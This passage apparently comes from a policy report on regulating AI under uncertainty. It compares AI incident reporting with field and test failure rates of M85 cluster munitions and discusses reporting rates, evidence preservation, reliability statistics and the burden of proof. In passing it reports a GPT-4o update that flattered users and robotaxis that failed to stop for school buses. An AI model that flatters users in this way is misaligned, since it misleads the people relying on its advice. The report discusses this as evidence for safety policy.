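The first two figures are not rates of law-breaking, and Mumtaz and colleagues state that their coding is no substitute for a legal ruling. Articles 72 and 73 did not apply to anyone until August 2026. News stories about a biased hiring tool also seldom mention whether its maker has a monitoring plan, and a confidential report to an authority would not normally appear in the press. Mumtaz and colleagues treat missing evidence inconsistently. For the AI Act, they mostly count missing evidence of monitoring as non-compliance, but for data protection law, they put 92.2 percent of 219 incidents in a separate category for insufficient evidence.

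The researchers rated 87.5 percent of the incidents that organisations found themselves as at least partly compliant with Article 72, against 5.3 percent of those that outsiders found. They acknowledge that 24 cases is a small sample and that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in other ways. A more basic problem is that they judged whether a company monitored its system partly by how the incident came to light. An incident found by internal monitoring was therefore likely to pass, and part of the seventeenfold difference comes from the method.

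The study shows that public reports rarely contain enough information to judge whether a company was monitoring its product. It does not show that outsiders find 95 percent of all AI failures. A company that finds a fault and quietly fixes it has no reason to tell a journalist, so the case is unlikely to reach the database.

Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently code some 1,400 incidents, following instructions he had fixed in advance. He kept 1,213 of them and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80 percent. Using two models helps catch coding errors, but it can't recover facts missing from the original account. If an article doesn't mention that a company switched its system off, both models may code the system as not stopped.

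### What 20 reports can mean

Suppose an authority receives 20 reports in a year about an AI system that advises doctors on drug doses. If doctors and companies report 80 percent of incidents, there were 25, but if they report only 10 percent, there were 200. The authority doesn't know the reporting rate, or whether doctors used the system one million times or ten million.

| Share of incidents reported | Actual incidents | Rate with 1 million uses | Rate with 10 million uses |
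|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 80% | 25 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 400,000 |

The highest of the four rates is 80 times the lowest, although all come from the same 20 reports. Chance adds much less uncertainty. If the authority knew the exposure and the reporting share, a standard 95 percent interval around 20 reports would run from about 12 to 31.

When reporting is incomplete, a regulator that judges companies by the number of reports can also penalise a company for becoming safer and more open. Say a company has 200 incidents in one year and 10 percent are reported. The next year it halves the incidents to 100 by improving the product, and trains its customers so well that they report 80 percent. The regulator now receives 80 reports instead of 20.

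### Remedies, costs and developers' objections

Reporting exposure is probably the easiest improvement, because many companies already count uses of their systems to bill customers or plan capacity. For a chatbot, useful figures might include the number of conversations, how many were very long and how many involved minors. Developers can object that such figures reveal their sales to competitors. An authority could receive the figures in confidence and publish only rates, though the public would then have to trust its calculations. For models that anyone can download, even the developer doesn't know how much they are used.

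By the time a company learns of an incident, the relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented", according to the introduction to the European code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems treats editing log files and disabling monitoring tools as changes that could obstruct an investigation. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office can order companies it supervises to keep data needed to check their compliance. Perez surveyed 40 AI laws and other governance instruments and found none that fully specifies what someone must preserve when a system is stopped.

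People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and a thief or a court might obtain any conversation that is stored. In 2025 an American court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, and OpenAI fought the order on privacy grounds. Keeping a random 1 percent of conversations would reduce the danger, but it would preserve only about two of every 200 serious incidents. A better compromise is to keep all conversations briefly and keep longer only those that a user, a member of staff or a filter has flagged, although this loses any incident that nobody flags in time.

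Outside investigators can look for what a company missed. Perez wants supervising authorities and independent evaluators to have an enforceable right to the evidence, so that access does not depend on the company's goodwill. The AI Office can already appoint independent experts and auditors to help it supervise some systems. Developers worry about revealing trade secrets, and a detailed account of how someone got past a safeguard could help other attackers. These concerns are a good reason to limit who sees the full evidence and to delay publication until the company has fixed the fault, but a weaker reason to withhold the evidence from investigators who have agreed to secrecy.

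Employees may know about an incident before any authority does. Companies that sign the European code promise not to retaliate against people who give authorities information they reasonably believe is true about systemic risks. According to the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting still saw gaps in the legal protection and recommended a dedicated channel that allowed anonymous communication. The AI Office opened a whistleblower channel in November 2025. California protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out many colleagues who might come across one. Wider protection would bring more mistaken or malicious reports that someone would have to investigate.

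Fear of lawsuits also discourages reporting. Under the European code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but an injured person can still use the facts in it. Lawmakers could bar courts from using the report as evidence while leaving the underlying logs available. Companies might then write more candidly, but this would disadvantage injured people, who may not know which logs to ask for without the report.

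The complaint about workload has some merit. If an AI system at an electricity company fails and exposes customers' data, the company may have to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours under EU cybersecurity law, plus a separate notice under data protection law. The AI Act removes some of the duplication, and the European Commission promised to explain later how the remaining duties fit together. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reports that industry has broadly criticised the Act for leaving many terms in its definition of a serious incident vague or undefined. Vague terms also make the data less reliable, because a cautious company will report events that a less cautious one leaves out, so the difference in their counts will partly reflect how cautiously they interpret the terms.

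Requiring reports of only the worst incidents reduces the work of reporting but leaves out near-misses. Under the code, a company is expected to report patterns such as near-miss data only when it finds them in its monitoring and can reasonably connect them to a serious incident. An authority could instead require full reports of serious incidents and a simple monthly count of lesser ones, along with a measure of exposure, such as how much the system was used.

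Even with all these measures, an authority can only guess how many incidents nobody noticed. To estimate that number, inspectors have to choose hospitals, employers or conversations at random, whether or not anyone has complained, and check each by the same rule. King and colleagues could not do this in Lebanon because they knew only of strike sites with duds. Suppose inspectors checked a random sample of hospitals using the drug-dosing system and found 30 incidents, of which the authority already knew about six. That would suggest that about 20 percent of incidents are reported, so the 20 reports would stand for about 100 incidents. The reporting share would then be measured rather than guessed, though with so few cases the true total could easily be half or double that estimate.

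The rarer failures are, the more conversations inspectors have to read to find one. If one chatbot conversation in 10,000 causes serious harm, they would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one harmful conversation. At two minutes each, that is 1,000 hours of reading private conversations. Software could do most of the reading, but somebody would have to check how many harmful conversations it missed. Neither inspectors nor software would find harms that happen after the user has closed the chat.

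## How to weigh a safety argument against a record

Norway's 2006 test counted duds from 192 shells, while the three measured sites in Lebanon had only eight shells in total. The larger sample isn't enough reason to trust the test, because the test measured how bomblets behave on gravel, and even one shell from Lebanon is strong evidence that they behaved differently there.

### What one shell can show

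One shell at Bafliyah opened normally and left six duds among its 49 bomblets. Treating this as "five or more" leaves room for one miscounted dud. If each bomblet fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of exactly *k* duds in a shell is

C(49, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(49 − *k*)

where C(49, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* bomblets out of 49. At the tested rate of 1.11 percent, the chances of five, six, seven and so on add up to about 0.00021, or one shell in 4,800. At a failure rate of 10 percent they add up to about 55 percent.

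Dividing 55 percent by 0.00021 gives a likelihood ratio of about 2,600, which means such a shell is about 2,600 times as likely if the true rate in Lebanon was 10 percent as if the tested rate applied there. The probability that the 10 percent rate is true also depends on what a person believed beforehand, so the ratio alone does not give it. Multiplying the earlier odds by the ratio gives the new odds. An officer who trusted the test might have given the 10 percent rate one chance in 100, or odds of 1 to 99. This one shell would change the odds to about 26 to 1 in favour of 10 percent, a probability of about 96 percent.

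That calculation gives the field evidence too much weight, for two reasons. First, King and colleagues knew of strike sites only because somebody had found duds there, so their sample excluded shells that left none. Second, bomblets from one shell can fail together. In the Norwegian tests, one or two bomblets per shell often exploded in mid-air, and in an extreme case ten did. The fragments can damage neighbouring bomblets. Bomblets also collide and tangle, and all 49 come out of the same spinning shell.

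The table shows how much each problem weakens the evidence:

| Assumption | Chance of the result at the tested rate | Chance at 10 percent | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every shell is equally likely to be studied | 1 in 4,800 | 55% | 2,600 |
| Only shells with at least one dud can be found | 1 in 2,000 | 55% | 1,100 |
| A shell with twice the duds is twice as likely to be found | 1 in 510 | 72% | 370 |
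| Researchers look at 107 shells with duds and report only the worst | 1 in 19 | Almost certain | 19 |
| Only shells with at least one dud can be found, and failures cluster | 1 in 16 | 55% | 9 |

The fourth row is based on assumptions deliberately unfavourable to the study, with one shell at each of the 107 places on the clearance list and a team that picks the worst. In fact, the mine action centre assigned sites by location. The last row shows a case in which one shell in 50 malfunctions and a fifth of its bomblets fail, while the other shells do well enough to keep the average at 1.11 percent. Four such shells in Norway would have left more than a third of the 104 duds. That is a lot of clustering, but the published totals don't rule it out.

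A ratio of 9 from one shell would not persuade a determined sceptic, but there were three measured sites. If their failures had separate causes, the ratios multiply to more than 600, even if each site counts only as much as a single shell. The sites may have shared a cause, such as a large propellant charge or a bad production batch, but a cause that affected Israeli shells across Lebanon would be a reason why the field rate really was higher rather than a reason to dismiss it.

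The evidence against the tested rate therefore holds after both corrections, but the evidence for exactly 10 percent is much weaker. At a failure rate of 5 percent, about one shell in ten would leave five or more duds, so the result from the Bafliyah shell is less than six times as likely at 10 percent as at 5 percent.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

Often a regulator has a safety argument and no field record to compare it with. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's risk figure is the probability of disaster if the expert's argument is sound. The overall risk has to include the possibility that it isn't:

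overall risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

Suppose a developer claims a one in a million risk of disaster, but a reviewer thinks there is a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw in the argument and a 1 percent risk of disaster if there is one. The total risk is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the claimed risk. Nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. If the developer used the same argument to claim a risk of one in a billion, the total would hardly change, but halving the chance of a flaw would almost halve it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of disaster probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no human argument is reliable enough to support such a number as an overall risk.

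A 1 in 100 chance of a flaw is a plausible estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also cite hospital studies that imply errors in 1 to 2 percent of drug doses, even though staff have strong reasons to get the arithmetic right.

A safety argument can be flawed in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in its calculation. The American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954 is an example of a bad model. Its designers understood the physics but left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. The argument for the M85 also had a bad model. Its arithmetic was correct, but flat gravel and moderate propellant charges did not represent conditions in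 Lebanon well.

More data of the same kind can't fix a bad model. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes software that recognised 2,334 traffic cones in a test and missed 106. The sample is large enough to leave little statistical doubt about the 95.7 percent detection rate, but the paper adds uncertainty by hand because the test images may not be good enough.

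A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than claimed. Ord and colleagues accept this in general but answer that almost any correction to an extremely small claimed risk will raise it. Allowing for flaws matters less when the claimed risk is large, though it can still make a noticeable difference. If there was a 10 percent chance that the Norwegian test did not represent real use, and M85s would fail 10 percent of the time in that case, a commander should have expected a failure rate of about 2 percent instead of 1.11 percent.

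The risk if the argument is flawed is usually the hardest number to estimate. A system can be safe even when the argument for its safety is flawed. Physicists at the Brookhaven laboratory had run a particle collider for five years before two critics noticed a gap in its safety argument, and the corrected estimate of the risk was still below one in a trillion a year. METR's reviewers likewise rejected much of Anthropic's argument but agreed that the risk was low.

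A second argument helps if it does not share the weaknesses of the first. Two independent arguments, each with a 1 percent chance of a flaw, would both be flawed only once in 10,000 cases. Two arguments that rely on the same test results offer much less protection.

### What running without failure adds

A record with no failures seems like the best possible news, but it supports only modest claims. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider software that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, judged by someone who has no other information about it. They show that the chance of a further time *t* without failure is

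*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50 percent chance of running another 1,000 without one and a 10 percent chance of running another 9,000. Aircraft makers have had to show that some catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion hours. Engineers with only a failure-free record as evidence would have to run a system for a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years, to have a 50 percent chance of another billion without a failure.

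Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that show up often get fixed first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, running the system nearly twelve times as long increased the average time to the next failure less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

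A company's past success is weaker evidence of safety than it might appear. If its engineering method produced a sufficiently safe system in all ten earlier projects, the same kind of reasoning gives the next project an 11 in 12 chance of doing so. That generously assumes that a new kind of AI model resembles the earlier projects.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier paper and found that its limits still held. Faster computers allowed far more simulated operation, but engineers then had to worry about whether the simulator and the software that judged its results were correct. They also suggested that regulators could openly set weaker requirements for a new system's first years, and treat this as a political decision about acceptable risk instead of claiming more than the evidence supports.

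Conservative Bayesian methods combine a safety argument with a failure-free record. An assessor states only a limited belief about the system, and the calculation assumes the worst case consistent with it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to driverless cars. Suppose engineering evidence makes an assessor 90 percent confident that a car is at least a hundred times safer than a human driver. In the worst case, the other 10 percent is the chance that the car is only just less safe than a human driver. The odds that the car is safer are therefore 9 to 1, and the failure-free record must raise them to 19 to 1 to give 95 percent confidence.

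A very safe car would almost certainly cover 69 million miles without a death, while a car with the human death rate would have about a 47 percent chance of doing so. Such a record is therefore about 2.1 times as likely for the very safe car, which is just enough to raise the assessor's odds that the car is very safe from 9 to 1 (90 percent) to 19 to 1 (95 percent). The assessor needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but would need 476 million if the initial confidence were only 10 percent. A good safety argument can reduce the required driving by 200 million miles, but only if the initial 90 percent is justified, and the driving record doesn't show how the assessor arrived at that figure.

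The method also assumes that each mile is a separate trial. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that this assumption can make the results extremely optimistic. A car that drives the same easy route 10,000 times has a long record but may never have met a stopped school bus. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), they found cases where a perfect record justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures. This may be because a few failures show that the tests could find faults.

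Under one set of assumptions in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), no amount of failure-free running restores the confidence lost after a single failure. The result depends on what the assessor believed beforehand and on whether anyone knows which type of failure occurred. So after a crash, a good explanation of the cause can be more useful to the assessor than many more miles of driving.

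### When an update makes an old record irrelevant

Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can reduce reliability by any amount. A record from before an update therefore counts only to the extent that someone can justify believing the new version is no worse.

Zhao and colleagues show that the number of miles a new version of a car needs to drive depends heavily on how sure assessors are that it is no worse than the old version. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles without a death. If assessors are certain, the new version needs no further miles. If they are 99 percent sure, it needs about 19 million miles of its own, and if they are 80 percent sure, about 170 million.

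The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles the old version needed because confidence in the old version's engineering started at 90 percent, whereas the assurance that the new version is no worse than the old one is only 80 percent. In this example, if that assurance falls to 10 percent or less, there is no confidence in the new version in the worst case, however far the old one has driven.

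A new setting, like new software, can make an old record count for less. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises the common habit of either counting old evidence in full or discarding it. In its example, a car has been through 1,000 traffic situations in winter without a failure, and assessors are 90 percent sure that summer is no more dangerous. The winter record is then worth about 120 failure-free situations in summer. Many more winter situations without a failure would add little, because the remaining doubt is about whether the two seasons are comparable.

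For ordinary software, engineers can sometimes justify such beliefs by tracing what a change affects. This is much harder for a trained model. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that data from old versions of a machine-learning component probably can't feasibly support a claim about a new version, because nobody can explain the models well enough. That may be too strict for a small change followed by thorough tests. But it fits the GPT-4o update, where months of experience with the old model were little help in predicting how much the new one would flatter people.

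Aviation already has rules about when old evidence stops being valid. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes DO-330, a standard for software tools that engineers use in certifying aircraft. If nothing has changed, the maker can reuse a tool's earlier approval. If only the operating environment has changed, the approval lapses unless the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, it needs a new approval, although an analysis of the change may show that parts of the old evidence are still valid.

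Zietsman uses these rules to promote his own framework for documents that govern AI. He acknowledges that aviation's main software standard doesn't work for AI models, because engineers can't trace their behaviour line by line to written requirements. The rule about who must prove equivalence could still work. The FDA has moved in this direction by letting makers of medical AI set out in advance which changes they may make and what drop in performance would require a new submission.

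### The burden of proof as a choice between errors

A regulator can permit a product that does more harm than good or forbid one that does more good than harm. If *p* is the probability that the product is harmful, forbidding it is the better choice when

*p* × cost of wrongly permitting it > (1 − *p*) × cost of wrongly forbidding it

For example, Maker C's hospital robots, described at the start of the report, have made 100 trips without a collision. Suppose they collide either as often as A's, once every 200 trips, or as rarely as B's, once every 200,000, and that both rates seemed equally likely at first. After the 100 trips, the probability that they collide as often as A's is about 38 percent. If wrongly permitting the robots is as bad as wrongly forbidding them, the regulator should permit them, because the probability is below the limit of 50 percent. If wrongly permitting them is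 nine times as bad, the limit falls to 10 percent, and the regulator should wait until they have made about 440 trips without a collision.

The evidence is the same in both cases, and the decision differs only because a mistake would do different harm. People often disagree about the harm because they would suffer from different mistakes. Wrongly permitting cluster munitions would harm villagers, while wrongly forbidding them might harm the soldiers left without them, for whom British ministers spoke.

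Wrongly forbidding a product also does harm that nobody records. Waymo estimates that its cars had about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If regulators had kept the cars off the road until Waymo proved that they killed fewer people than human drivers do, many of those 840 crashes would have happened, and nobody would have blamed the regulators.

The burden of proof should usually fall on whoever can produce the evidence most easily, which for AI is normally the developer. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) examined how an injured person could prove what went wrong with a cleaning robot, a delivery drone or a classroom robot. They argue that opaque and unpredictable models make this hard even for an expert with full access to the developer's documents and logs. They conclude that the law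 should ease the burden on victims, for example by presuming that the product was at fault unless the company proves otherwise, or by imposing strict liability, under which the victim doesn't have to prove misconduct.

Liability rules decide who pays after an accident, so they can complement a decision about whether to permit a system but can't replace it. A company can compensate a person hit by a robot, but not the victims of a disaster that killed thousands and bankrupted it.

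### Three rules for missing evidence

Regulators can deal with missing evidence in at least three ways:

| Rule | What happens if nobody produces evidence | Main danger | The maker's incentive to collect field data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumed permission | The product stays in use | Harm continues while critics look for proof | Weak, because the data may count against the product |
| Presumed prohibition with argued exceptions | The product stays banned | Useful products never get a trial | Strong before approval if field trials are possible, weak afterwards |
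| Staged permission that lapses without field data | Permission ends on a fixed date | People are harmed during a stage, or the regulator renews permission anyway | Strong for as long as the maker wants to continue |

Presumed permission suits products whose worst failures are small, visible and easy to reverse. The law of war applied it to cluster munitions, whose failures are large, hard to see and hard to reverse. The Vienna text replaced it with a presumed prohibition and left the exceptions blank. A presumed prohibition suits severe, irreversible harm, but it favours makers who can afford elaborate tests. It can also reward testing under easy conditions unless the regulator specifies what the conditions must be.

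Under staged permission, a regulator could let Maker C's robots make 440 trips in one hospital, with sensors that record every contact. If the robots collide as often as Maker A's, about two collisions would be expected in those trips. If Maker C doesn't hand over the logs by the deadline, the robots stop. Maker D would also have to stop its robots, which made 2 million trips with no collision reports because nobody could file any.

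The regulator needs to know in advance what to measure. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, mentions safety performance indicators, which measure whether a particular claim in a safety argument still holds in use. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o had no such indicator for honest advice.

An expiry date also works only if people are willing to enforce it. The Pentagon dropped Gates's deadline for replacing its old cluster munitions thirteen months before it was due to take effect. A hospital that has reorganised its wards around an alarm would also press hard for an extension. The threat to enforce the date is more credible if users have kept an alternative, such as nurses who still check patients without the software.

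Releasing a product in stages doesn't always make it safe to try. Restricting an AI model to one city wouldn't limit the harm if the model helped someone there start a pandemic. Staging also suits bomblets poorly, because duds from the first stage would remain in fields even if the regulator cancelled the second.

### The precautionary case and Sunstein's objection

The precautionary principle holds that regulators may act against a serious danger before they have proof of it. Under the mild version in the UN's 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not postpone cost-effective measures for lack of full scientific certainty. Stronger versions require those who promote an activity to show that it is safe.

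The case for precaution is that if a regulator wrongly delays a useful product, people lose its benefits for a time, but if it wrongly permits a product that does irreversible harm, nobody can correct the mistake. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the larger the possible disaster, the less probable it has to be before people should take it seriously. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against the launch in 1986 without large statistical trials to support them. The paper adds that choosing to wait for better numbers also carries risks.

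In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance because every option carries risks. A ban can also lead to deaths, so the principle would forbid both the ban and the product. He argues that people who apply the principle miss this contradiction because they pay attention to some risks and overlook others. British ministers made a similar point about the large shells that would replace cluster munitions.

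Sunstein is right that pointing to a danger on one side cannot settle where the burden of proof belongs, because excessive caution might also do harm. In the Swedish breast screening trial, radiologists found more cancers when they used AI. A health service that refused to use such software until it had decades of field data would miss some of those cancers while it waited.

But the objection doesn't support presumed permission, which also protects against only one of the errors. Defenders of precaution can accept that both errors matter and still give more weight to irreversible harm, and Sunstein himself supports special precautions against catastrophe. Defenders can also ask for evidence that a ban would be dangerous. The ministers gave no data for their claim about large shells, so it deserved no more trust by default than the critics' claims about duds.

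Another objection is that the principle could prohibit almost anything, since anyone can imagine a huge but very unlikely disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answers the objection only if those probabilities are well founded, and they are judgements rather than measured rates. Ord and colleagues offer a better reply. Dropping a pencil might in theory destroy the world, but so might keeping hold of it, and with no plausible mechanism for either, the two possibilities cancel out. Precaution therefore needs a specific account of how the harm could happen. There was a complete account of how bomblets could cause harm long before anyone counted the duds in Lebanon.

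### How far the comparison with munitions goes

Clearance teams can find, photograph and count duds, but many harms from AI are harder to establish. If a patient dies of sepsis after an alarm does not sound, or a teenager dies after months of conversations with a chatbot, people can agree about the death and still disagree about whether the software contributed to it. A regulator who insisted on a failure rate as clear as the one in Lebanon might therefore never get one.

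Developers can usually change or withdraw an AI product, whereas nobody can recall a dud munition. OpenAI, for example, restored the earlier version of GPT-4o within days. Being able to reverse a release is a good reason to accept weaker evidence beforehand if harms appear quickly and someone is watching for them, but not if the harms are slow or hidden. A correction may also fail, as when some Waymos still drove past stopped school buses after the company said it had corrected the software.

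A regulator can reasonably accept more risk when the people who bear it also benefit and know what the risk is. The people at risk from AI products often do benefit from them. Passengers choose to ride in a Waymo, and patients may live longer because of an alarm, whereas the farmers of South Lebanon neither chose the M85 nor gained anything from it. But this reason for accepting more risk applies only partly to AI products, because pedestrians have not agreed to share the road with a robotaxi, and patients seldom know which software is monitoring them.

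These differences don't apply equally to every AI system. A model with public weights is like a dud because its developer cannot recall it. Software that selects targets is like the M85 because the people it endangers are not its users and have no say in whether an army keeps it. For such systems, a regulator has little reason to accept weaker evidence beforehand on the grounds that problems might be corrected later.
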